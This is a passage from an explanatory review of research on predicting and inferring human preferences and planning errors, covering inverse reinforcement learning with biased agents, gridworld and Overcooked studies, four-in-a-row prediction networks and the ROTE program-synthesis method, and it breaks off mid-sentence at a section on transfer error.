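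In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) did predict people, though with a different kind of network. They used 75 recordings of people searching for injured victims in a damaged building in the video game Minecraft, and held out 20% of them. They used fixed rules to track what the player had seen and to plan the route to a given target, and trained a neural network only to predict the target, which was the next room or victim. The network predicted the target correctly 73% of the time.

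Accuracy rose to 84% when the researchers tied some of the network's internal units to ten named concepts, such as the time left, a victim in view, or whether the player had been told what a warning beep meant. It fell to 69% without the concepts for what players had been told, and to 41% without the timer concepts as well. Accuracy therefore depended more on which concepts the researchers chose than on whether they used any. The test set had only 15 recordings, all from the same rescue task, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would predict people on a new map.

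## Learning an agent's planning errors in gridworlds

ToMnet predicts an agent's moves without separating what the agent wants from how well it plans. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to separate the two by inferring the rewards behind the agent's behaviour. Much of this research aims to build AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, because it is hard to write down everything a person wants, and a system that only copied people would also copy their mistakes.

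The usual method treats mistakes as random. Researchers have tried to learn the mistakes from data instead, but this works only if they also assume something about the person's goals or competence.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, which applies quantal response to sequences of moves. On square $s$ the agent makes move $a$ with probability

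$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp[\beta\, Q(s,a)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta\, Q(s,a')]}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $\beta$ is the precision, $Q$ is the long-run value of the move, and $r$, $\gamma$ and $V$ are defined as in value iteration. If a move can take the agent to an unintended square, $V$ is an average over the squares where the agent might end up.

Suppose a walker has two routes to a goal worth 10 points, and each step costs 1 point. The long route is safe and takes six steps, so it is worth $10 - 6 = 4$ points. The short route takes four steps, but on the last one she has a 30% chance of slipping into a hole, where she loses 10 points and never reaches the goal. The short route is therefore worth $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 - 4 = 0$ points on average. With a precision of 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational walker takes the long route 88% of the time.

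Now suppose she thinks the chance of slipping is only 5%. The short route then seems to be worth 5, so she takes it every day. The Boltzmann model gives ten short walks in a row a probability of less than one in a billion. Changing the precision can't explain her behavior, because the better route is at least as likely as the worse one at every precision. An observer who knows the true risk and every payoff except the hole's can explain her choice only by concluding that she likes falling in, since the short route is better only if the hole is worth more than 3.3 points to her.

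The formula also doesn't describe people who plan around their own mistakes, because $Q$ assumes perfect play after the current move. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) gives the example of a ship's captain who would most like to reach port A. The direct route runs close to dangerous water, and she knows she makes steering errors when she is tired, so she sails to port B. An observer who assumes she plans perfectly can't recover her preferences, however many voyages they watch.

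### One behaviour, many explanations

An obvious solution is to infer the walker's goal and her mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot settle either. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns rewards into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ give the same policy. All of these explain why the walker takes the short route:

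| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the goal and avoid the hole | Underestimates the risk of slipping, and picks the route that looks best |
| To reach the goal or else fall into the hole | Makes no mistakes |
| Nothing | Takes the short route whatever the payoffs are |
| To take the short route for its own sake | Does whatever pays most immediately |
| To miss the goal and fall into the hole | Underestimates the risk of slipping, and picks the route that looks worst |

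Watching her on other maps could rule out the second explanation, for example if she carefully walks around a hole in plain view. It can't rule out the last three, because a version of each fits any behaviour on any map.

All five explanations predict the same walks, so an observer can predict the person's behaviour without knowing which one is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows her entire policy. But the explanations differ on what would help her. For example, a fence around the hole would help the walker in the first row but not the one in the second.

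When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest does not help either. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The explanation "She wants nothing and just does this" adds very little to that program. Reversing an explanation, as the last row of the table reverses the first, lengthens its program by little more than two minus signs.

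They argue that the explanation we would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify how much of each choice is due to bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect for each product and person.

That last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. An account of someone's goals and biases could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate her behaviour, just as the laws of physics are complex but still describe the world more briefly than a list of events would. Even if this objection is right, the problem of reversed explanations remains, because the reverse of the reasonable explanation is about as short as the original.

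### Adding assumptions or data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's motives.

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two ways this might turn out. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would let an algorithm make sense of psychology papers and novels and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too similar for a few examples to separate them. The effect of irrelevant numbers on prices, for instance, looks formally much like a preference. A more intelligent algorithm would not solve this, because the examples would still not determine the boundary between the two.

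Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. People discount the future more in their actions than in their stated preferences, so differences between the two could reveal a bias. The comparison still requires an assumption about which is closer to what the person really wants.

Another possibility is to look at how the person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a poker bet with a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. She may want to win money and think four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confident play that he has them. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But reading the code this way requires knowing what its variables stand for, and nobody has such labels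 for a human brain.

### Learning the planner from demonstrations

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tested how well an algorithm could learn biases from data with as few assumptions as possible. The paper used a differentiable planner, a neural network that takes a map and its rewards and returns a probability for each move on each square. "Differentiable" means a computer can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights or any reward would change the predicted moves.

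The planner is a value iteration network. In ordinary value iteration, each sweep updates a square from its neighbours, so a small filter applied to every square can do the calculation. The network performs ten sweeps but learns the numbers in the filter from data. It can therefore learn to plan like someone who underestimates the risk of slipping. When the rewards are known, training adjusts the filter until the predicted moves match the demonstrator's. When the planner is known, the same procedure adjusts the rewards instead.

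Shah and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on all similar maps, and each adds one assumption to get around the ambiguity:

- **Some known rewards.** The researchers know what the demonstrator wanted on 7,000 maps. They train the planner on those and then use it to infer the rewards on another 1,000.
- **Near-optimal planning.** The researchers know none of the rewards but assume that the demonstrator plans fairly well. They first train the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent on 7,000 maps. They then adjust the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

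The maps were random 14-by-14 gridworlds in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties and moves sometimes went sideways. All the demonstrators were simulated. One was optimal and five were biased:

- The overconfident agent was too sure that its moves would succeed, and the underconfident agent was not sure enough.
- The myopic agent planned only a few steps ahead.
- Two agents gave too much weight to immediate rewards. The naive one set out for a large reward but stopped at a smaller one on the way. The sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it.

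Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose its moves by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators in all.

To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the resulting policy earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents and then kept it fixed. They also compared against an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour. The averages below come from their results for individual demonstrators.

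| Planner used for inference | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learned from some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned assuming near-optimal planning | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

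Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues found that this benefit was small compared with the loss from using a network that plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, while the learned planners recovered 86% to 89%.

Their conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. When the demonstrators were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than the learned planners because it treated random moves as deliberate. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better than all of the learned planners, but the paper does not report one.

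The exact planner's 96% also suggests that the systematic biases mattered little in this test. This is partly because of how the test was scored. As Shah and colleagues point out, an observer who identifies the best square can earn nearly the maximum by going there and staying. Even a biased agent therefore gives the observer enough information if it eventually reaches that square.

The assumption of near-optimal planning was essential for inferring the rewards. Training the planner and the rewards together from a random start produced inferred rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on maps with the same rewards and new walls, this version predicted the moves of all six noiseless demonstrators best. It was right 72% of the time for the optimal demonstrator, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. The exact planner inferred that demonstrator's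 rewards almost perfectly but predicted only 26% of its moves, partly because there are often several equally good moves from a square. A model can therefore predict behaviour well, even on new maps, when the rewards it infers are badly wrong.

Each of the 8,000 demonstrations was a full policy, which specifies the agent's choice on every square of the map. No person could provide this much data. The algorithms can also work with single routes, but these contain much less information.

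### Limited thinking as a hidden budget

Another approach is to assume a particular kind of mistake and learn only its size. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, assume that people plan sensibly but stop thinking too early. Boltzmann rationality cannot represent this, because its probabilities depend on how good a move is and not on how hard it is to find. For example, it cannot explain why an agent goes to its favourite exit when the route is easy to see, but settles for another when the route to the favourite is equally long but runs through a confusing maze.

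In their model, agent $i$ runs a planning algorithm for $b$ steps and then acts on the best answer so far. The observer does not know $b$, so the forecast averages over the possible budgets:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\; \pi_b(a \mid s; R)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy after $b$ steps of planning, and $p_i(b)$ is the probability that the agent stops there. Training estimates these probabilities, usually together with the rewards. This is computationally feasible because a 20-step run of the algorithm also produces the results for every smaller number of steps.

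They first tested this on mazes with five exits, using simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model recovered these numbers almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. This shows that the method can work, but the comparison isn't fair, because the agents followed the budget model exactly. The Boltzmann model also did worse than random guessing, which should be right about 25% of the time with four possible moves. It valued each move by the best exit still reachable afterwards and ignored distance, so it might rate a step in the wrong direction as highly as a step toward the exit.

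The other tests used human data. In a colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. If two of them are purple, a speaker may call the bluer one "blue", expecting the listener to work out what she means. A literal listener, who takes words at face value, has much the same role as a level-0 player. The budget is the number of times the speaker and listener reason about each other. The data contained 46,994 rounds from 948 games.

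In chess, the budget is the number of steps in a tree search over possible continuations of the game. The comparison model for chess fixed the length of the search and varied how much the search explored unfamiliar moves, so this was not a test against Boltzmann rationality. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the speaker's colour or the player's next move, using separate parameters for each skill level.

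| | Colours | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning or search | 83.3% | 42.1% |
| Fixed amount of reasoning or search | 83.0% | 43.6% |
| Comparison model | 83.9% | 43.8% |
| Inferred budget | 84.0% | 44.2% |

The gains in accuracy are tiny. When the researchers grouped the colour games by difficulty instead of skill, the budget model did slightly worse than the one with no reasoning (82.7%).

In the colour game, the inferred budgets represented the weakest pairs as purely literal speakers, and stronger pairs as a mixture of literal speakers and ones who reasoned about the listener. In chess, budgets were larger for players with higher ratings, for players facing stronger opponents and in games with more time per move. The effect of time is good evidence that the budget measures something like thinking, since more time allows a longer search. The link with skill is harder to interpret, because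 a strong player may recognise good moves at once from experience, and the model would still represent this as a longer search. The exploration parameter also changed with skill and time, though less clearly.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) studies limited attention instead of limited search. Its simulated drivers plan on a simplified map that leaves out some objects, and each driver has biases towards noticing or ignoring ice, traffic cones or parked cars. A driver who ignores ice plans a route that would be good if the road had no ice. The observer knows the rewards and infers only the biases.

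With 125 drives per agent, the method estimated the bias about cones better than the one about parked cars. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. In the model, drivers also choose what to notice by how much it matters, so they tend to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and their driving reveals little about that bias.

### How much a wrong model costs

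No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small inaccuracies distort the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in any task with continuous actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts while the reward inferred from their actions is far from the true one. In the proof, this person departs from the model at precisely the actions that the observer recorded, which real people are unlikely to do.

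They also proved a more encouraging result. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed one $\tilde\pi$, over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The main condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises cannot become more attractive as that reward rises further. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

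They then used three gridworlds to simulate agents that underestimated the risk of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the size of the bias. They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to copy this play and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the assumed model closer to this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

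Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because doubling every reward changes the reward values a lot without changing which behaviour is best, and two reward functions with nearly equal values can favour opposite behaviour. They also object that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Their own measure gives zero error when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Using this measure, they find that very mild mistakes in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

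The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate ask what an observer can guarantee across a class of reward functions, while Hong and colleagues' experiments cover a few plausible biases, with a single unknown number in each task. The experiments are a reason to expect better models of people to help in practice, but they can't show that a model is accurate enough to rely on when nobody knows the true reward.

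### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A person's goals can be harder to infer when they plan perfectly than when they plan badly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans well merges between the same two cars whether or not she likes speed, so her behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and merges if she doesn't.

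They simulated this with four possible sets of preferences. The table shows their scores converted to the geometric mean probability that an observer with the correct model gave to the true set.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Probability given to the true preferences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

With four possibilities, 25% is no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random environments and a gridworld. In the random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality they simulated could make rewards easier to infer than perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength and the observer had enough data. Even Boltzmann noise can help, because the agent's choices then reveal how strongly it prefers one option to another as well as which it prefers.

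The observer benefits this way only if it models the agent's irrationality well. When Chan and colleagues treated every biased agent as Boltzmann-rational, the inferences could be worse than keeping the original probabilities. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent takes a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to find a larger one. An observer that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational concludes that it values the two rewards about equally.

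The two studies' scores measure different things, so this result isn't necessarily much worse than the modest harm from wrong assumptions in Shah and colleagues' noiseless tests. Chan and colleagues used log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and fixed the observer's precision at 10. A lower precision would probably have made the observer less confident and the penalty smaller. In contrast, almost any mistake that leaves the best square in place has little effect on Shah and colleagues' score.

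The observer does not need to know the bias exactly. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The same was true when the observer confused two kinds of short-sightedness: ignoring everything beyond a few steps, and giving later rewards gradually less weight. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they have not tried this with real people.

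## Predicting people's moves in gridworlds and board games

Simulated agents are convenient test subjects because researchers know exactly how they work, but most of this research aims to predict people. The human data used for this ranges from 20 moves by one person to almost 11 million recorded games. Methods that use little human data rely instead on strong assumptions about how people behave, so their success depends on whether those assumptions hold for the people in the test.

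### Cloned players in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small gridworld. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. Each time step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with the object in front of them.

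The game is cooperative because wrong predictions do more harm in cooperative games. In a game of pure conflict, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent does at least as well as planned when the opponent makes a mistake. When the players cooperate, a partner's mistake lowers the agent's score, especially if the agent was relying on the partner to play well.

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing on Amazon Mechanical Turk for about 1,200 time steps per game. Discarding incomplete and very poor games left 12 to 17 for each of five kitchen layouts. They trained a small network on these games by behaviour cloning. To help it generalise from so few games, they gave it 64 hand-chosen features instead of the raw map, such as the relative positions of the other player, the nearest onion and the pots at each stage of cooking. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly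 walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

They split the games for each layout in half and trained a separate clone on each half. They used one clone as a training partner for a new agent and the other as a stand-in for an unfamiliar person when testing the agent. Agents trained only with copies of themselves did very well together but far worse with the unfamiliar clone. The agent trained with the first clone did much better with the unfamiliar one.

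Sixty people then played all five layouts, each person paired with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained with itself, one in a population of other agents, and one with a clone of human players. The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-trained one (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data usually acted as if their partner would walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The clone-trained agent could lead or follow.

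Its advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which the clones cannot do. The clones were also very poor models of people in two of the five layouts.

The experiment shows that a rough model of people can be useful, but its usefulness is only indirect evidence that it predicts them well. The clones act more randomly than a trained agent, so training with a clone may simply have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because training in a population should have had the same benefit but did not.

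Each clone also represents an average player, although people differ. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen and found that the people followed several different conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent meant to cope with many kinds of partner still added onions to the tomato soups, which ruined them. Later work such as *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses Carroll and colleagues' clones as stand-ins for people.

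### Learning a person's habits during the game

Boltzmann rationality needs no data from human games if the reward is known, but it can't explain a mistake that someone keeps making, as the example of the walker on the risky short route showed. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) add in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that it can't learn from such mistakes either. If a person has walked to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is better, a Boltzmann model given the rewards still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

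Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single moves or routes:

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp[\beta\, J(\pi)]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that a person with policy $\pi$ can expect. Better policies are more likely, and a person keeps the same policy throughout. Each observed move is therefore evidence about that policy, and Bayes' rule updates the forecast.

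We can work this out for a choice between two routes. Let $x$ be the person's habitual chance of taking A. Laidlaw and Dragan start from a distribution that favours consistent habits, in which $x$ is usually near 0 or 1, and then weight it by reward. If always taking A instead of B costs a total of 2 (after multiplying by the precision), the result is

$$p(x) \propto x^{-0.8}(1-x)^{-0.8}\,e^{-2x}$$

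The forecast for A is then 20% on the first day, 71% after the person has taken A once and 93% after four times.

A real game has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the current situation and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each list of numbers produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. They then drew 50,000 policies, recorded one game with each, and trained a second network to predict the next action from everything earlier in the game. This method required knowing the reward but used no human data.

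They tested the method on Carroll and colleagues' recordings in three layouts. It predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone trained on other people's games, while Boltzmann rationality did no better than random guessing.

That last result is weaker evidence against Boltzmann rationality than it seems, because the game advances almost seven times a second and most of the recorded actions are "stay". A model can therefore score well just by learning that people often do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still worse than the other two methods, and their own method was slightly less accurate than cloning at picking the exact move.

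The comparison with cloning is also uneven, because the new method uses everything the person has done so far, while the clone uses only the current situation. A clone with access to earlier moves might have done better. Laidlaw and Dragan also used the method to train cooking partners. These worked better than partners trained with a Boltzmann model, but the researchers tested them only with a cloned player, not with people.

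### Ten million games of four-in-a-row

A network trained on enough human data can predict people's moves without assumptions about rewards or habits. Researchers can also use it to find what a hand-built theory misses, much as Fudenberg and Liang did with decision trees for level-1 play.

Four-in-a-row is a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) developed a model of how people plan in this game. The model scores a position by counting patterns such as unfinished lines of two or three, then looks ahead from the most promising moves and drops the weak ones. To imitate human error, it adds noise to the scores and randomly leaves out some patterns.

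*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) compared this model with networks trained on 10,874,547 games that about 1.2 million people played against a computer opponent on a mobile app. The researchers trained 25 networks of different sizes and stopped when larger ones no longer predicted noticeably better. In held-out games, the largest network predicted 41.7% of people's moves correctly, and the planning model predicted 34.9%. The log-likelihoods correspond to an average (geometric mean) probability for people's moves of 15% under the network and 11% under the planning model.

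It was hard to improve the planning model by studying the moves it got wrong. Most positions beyond the opening occurred only once in the data, so nobody could tell whether a surprising move was a slip or something that many people would do. The network helps because it combines information from similar positions. If it also gives the move a low probability, the move was probably a slip. If it confidently predicts a move to which the planning model gives a low probability, the planning model is probably missing something.

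Kuperwajs and colleagues sorted positions by how much the two forecasts differed, inspected the largest differences by hand, and made three changes to the model:

- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, for no strategic reason. Adding this preference improved predictions slightly.
- The model often ignored an immediate threat because it preferred an attacking move elsewhere and dropped the defensive move before looking ahead. Giving extra weight to threats improved predictions much more.
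- People sometimes seemed to build or block lines that no longer had room for a fourth piece. Adding a preference for such lines did not improve predictions any further.

The first two changes closed about a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between the model and the network (0.031 of 0.30). The method therefore revealed a flaw in a model that researchers had already tested extensively, but left most of the gap unexplained.

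The network's accuracy isn't a strict upper limit either, because the network takes only the current board as input. A model that was also given the player's skill or earlier games might predict better. The computer opponent was a version of the planning model, and people may reach different positions when they play each other. An agreement with the app company prevented Kuperwajs and colleagues from publishing the games, which makes it harder for others to continue the search.

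### Writing programs that explain the moves

An observer may have only a short recording of one person. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that much everyday behaviour follows simple scripts, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. An observer can predict the next step of a script without knowing where the person is going or why.

Their algorithm, ROTE, looks for such a script in four steps:

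1. A language model receives the moves so far and writes 30 short Python programs that might have produced them. Each program takes the current situation and returns one action, and can keep track of what it is doing, such as "moving left".
2. The algorithm gives each program a starting weight, based on how probable the language model considered its text.
3. It runs each program on the recorded situations and reduces the program's weight for every wrong prediction. The language model can replace programs that predict nothing correctly.
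4. The programs vote on the next action according to their weights.

In the main experiments there are six possible actions. A program $\lambda$ with starting weight $p_0(\lambda)$ gets the final weight

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p_0(\lambda) \prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

where $h$ is the recorded history and $a_i$ is the action taken in situation $o_i$. The probability $p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$ is $1-\varepsilon$ if the program predicted that action and $\varepsilon/5$ if it did not. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows for slips, so one wrong prediction does not rule a program out. All slips are equally likely, however costly they are, as in the version of level-k that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested.

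Suppose there are just two programs with equal starting weights, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The first walks right until it meets a wall and then turns back. The second walks to a green block and picks it up. The player moves right three times towards the block, as both programs predict, so their weights stay equal. On reaching the block, the player moves right again. The first program gave this action a probability of 0.9 and the second only 0.02, so their weights are now 98% and 2%.

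The first program predicts that the player will move right next, and the second predicts a move left, back to the block. The weighted vote assigns a probability of 88% to right, 4% to left and 2% to each of the other four actions. If the player goes left, the two weights become equal again, because each program will have made one mistake.

AlphaEvolve also searched for programs that reproduce play, but it fitted them to hundreds of rounds per player, whereas ROTE writes new programs for each player after about 20 moves. These programs run very quickly, while a language model that predicts moves directly has to generate new text for every move.

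### Testing ROTE on scripts and people

Jha and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with walls and coloured blocks. They scripted ten agents, some of which patrolled back and forth or around the edge, while others planned routes to find blocks or carry them to a corner. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 50 moves for each agent and kept 100 of the 1,000 trajectories for testing.

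They compared ROTE with three other methods. The first, behaviour cloning, trained a network similar to ToMnet on the other 900 trajectories. The second asked a language model for the next move. The third, *AutoToM*, had a language model propose what the agent might want and believe, then used inverse planning to work out which explanation fit.

To produce the human data, ten people acted out the ten scripts as they understood them, without seeing the code, for 30 moves each. The table gives the accuracy of forecasts several moves ahead. For the other two methods, it shows the best result from three language models.

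| | Scripted agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 29.6% |
| Language model asked directly | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| AutoToM | 20.2% | 15.6% |
| Random guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% |

ROTE also predicted the moves of both scripted agents and people significantly better than behaviour cloning did. The 29.6% comes from the settings that Jha and colleagues list for human play, and other settings reached up to 32.9%. The programs capture something about how these people moved, but most forecasts several moves ahead were wrong.

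Another 25 people watched 20 moves by a human player and predicted the next five. Jha and colleagues conclude that ROTE predicts people's next moves as well as other people do. The human predictors had some advantages. They first watched three other recordings of the same player, which ROTE did not receive, and predicted only five moves ahead instead of ten.

However, ROTE and people differed widely on individual tasks despite their similar averages. ROTE did better on some repetitive scripts, such as going up when possible and otherwise down, but people were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and players who were moving blocks to a corner. ROTE's accuracy is therefore "human-level" only for this mixture of tasks, and adding more goal-directed ones would probably put people ahead.

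In another test, the algorithm observed a scripted agent for 20 moves on one map, then used the same programs and weights to predict its next ten moves on a new map. Its accuracy fell, though it still beat the other methods. One likely reason is that several programs can fit the same 20 moves. "Turn back after seven steps" and "turn back at a wall" may predict the same patrol on one map, but only the second works on a map with different walls. This test did not include human players.

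### Why the human result is limited

The scripted agents are short programs that switch between a few internal states, and ROTE asks the language model for programs of this kind. ROTE's lead on these agents therefore shows that it can recover a program when one produced the behavior.

Testing on human players only partly addresses this objection, because the experimenters told them to act out the same ten scripts. The players made mistakes and interpreted the scripts in their own ways, but people who choose their own goals, or change them halfway through, might be much harder to describe in a few lines of code.

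Jha and colleagues also tested ROTE on agents that did not follow a script. These agents were controlled by language models and did chores, such as tidying toys, in a simulated household. In its best setting, ROTE correctly predicted the type of the next action, such as picking something up, 54% of the time, compared with 33% for a language model asked directly. The prediction did not have to include which object the agent would pick up. This is better evidence that ROTE works beyond hand-written scripts, but these agents were not people either.

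Repetition might also explain much of the accuracy. Jha and colleagues checked how often agents returned to the same square or repeated an action, and describe the correlations with accuracy as extremely low. The correlation was 0.06 for repeated actions, but for repeated squares it was 0.30, which is not negligible.

Always predicting that the agent will repeat its previous move would have been a simple and helpful benchmark, but the paper does not report how this rule performs. On a clear row of eight squares, an agent that walks back and forth repeats its previous move six times out of seven, so the rule would work well for the next step, though less well for ten steps.

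Each human player was alone on the map, so they didn't have to anticipate anyone else. In Overcooked and four-in-a-row, a good move depends on what the other player is about to do. A script could include a reaction to another player, but this experiment does not test whether ROTE can find such scripts.

The competing methods could also have been stronger. Behaviour cloning may have done badly here mainly because it learned from only about 45,000 moves, far less data than the original ToMnet or the four-in-a-row networks had. ROTE was given only 20 moves of each player, but its language model had already learned from a vast amount of text and code, probably including many gridworld programs.

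AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, far below random guessing. This suggests that it failed to produce usable answers, so its low scores are weak evidence about inverse planning in general. ROTE's accuracy also depended on the language model. With a general-purpose model instead of one trained for coding, its accuracy on the scripted agents was between 26% and 31%, compared with 27% when the same model predicted moves directly. All three language models were small, with at most 16 billion parameters, and larger ones could change the scores and the ranking.

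## How well predictors carry over to new games, players and settings

When Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a new map, ROTE's programs predicted it less accurately, even though the agent had not changed. Most models for one-shot games have never been tested this way. Their held-out games came from the same collection as the training games, and as Liang explains, such a test estimates a model's error only on new data from the same distribution. A company that uses a model to design an auction will apply it to different people, and probably to a game unlike any in the training data.

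The most careful measurements of how well predictors carry over come from lotteries rather than games. Flexible algorithms predicted the value people put on lotteries slightly better than economic theories did when fitted and tested on the same group of participants, but sometimes much worse when tested on a different group. The algorithms predicted well for new people, and their errors came mainly from new lotteries. The evidence from games is more limited, but it shows that theories can also transfer badly.

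### Four kinds of transfer

A new setting can differ from the training data in at least four ways:

- The games are new but come from the same source, such as the same set of experiments or the same generator.
- The games have another size or structure, for example five actions instead of two, or many rounds instead of one.
- The players are other people.
- The task is of another kind, as when a researcher uses choices between lotteries to predict play in games.

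Testing a predictor on held-out games shows only how well it carries over to new games, not to new players or settings. Zhu and colleagues' follow-up also recruited new people, but from the same website. A few other tests went further. Using prompts tuned on the 11–20 game, Manning and Horton predicted play under quite different rules better than random guessing did. ToMnet predicted each species of random agent best when it had trained on that species.

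A model that can be applied to games of a different size may not predict them well. Poisson cognitive hierarchy can be applied to games with any number of actions, but Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated a much lower depth of reasoning in games with more than five actions. An estimate from small games would have overstated how deeply people reason in large ones.

### Transfer error and forecast intervals

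Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, developed a way to measure how well a prediction method carries over. They divide the available data into domains, each with a common source, such as one subject pool. If $f_T$ is the prediction rule that a researcher gets by fitting a model on the training domains $T$, its transfer error on a new domain $d$ is its average loss there:

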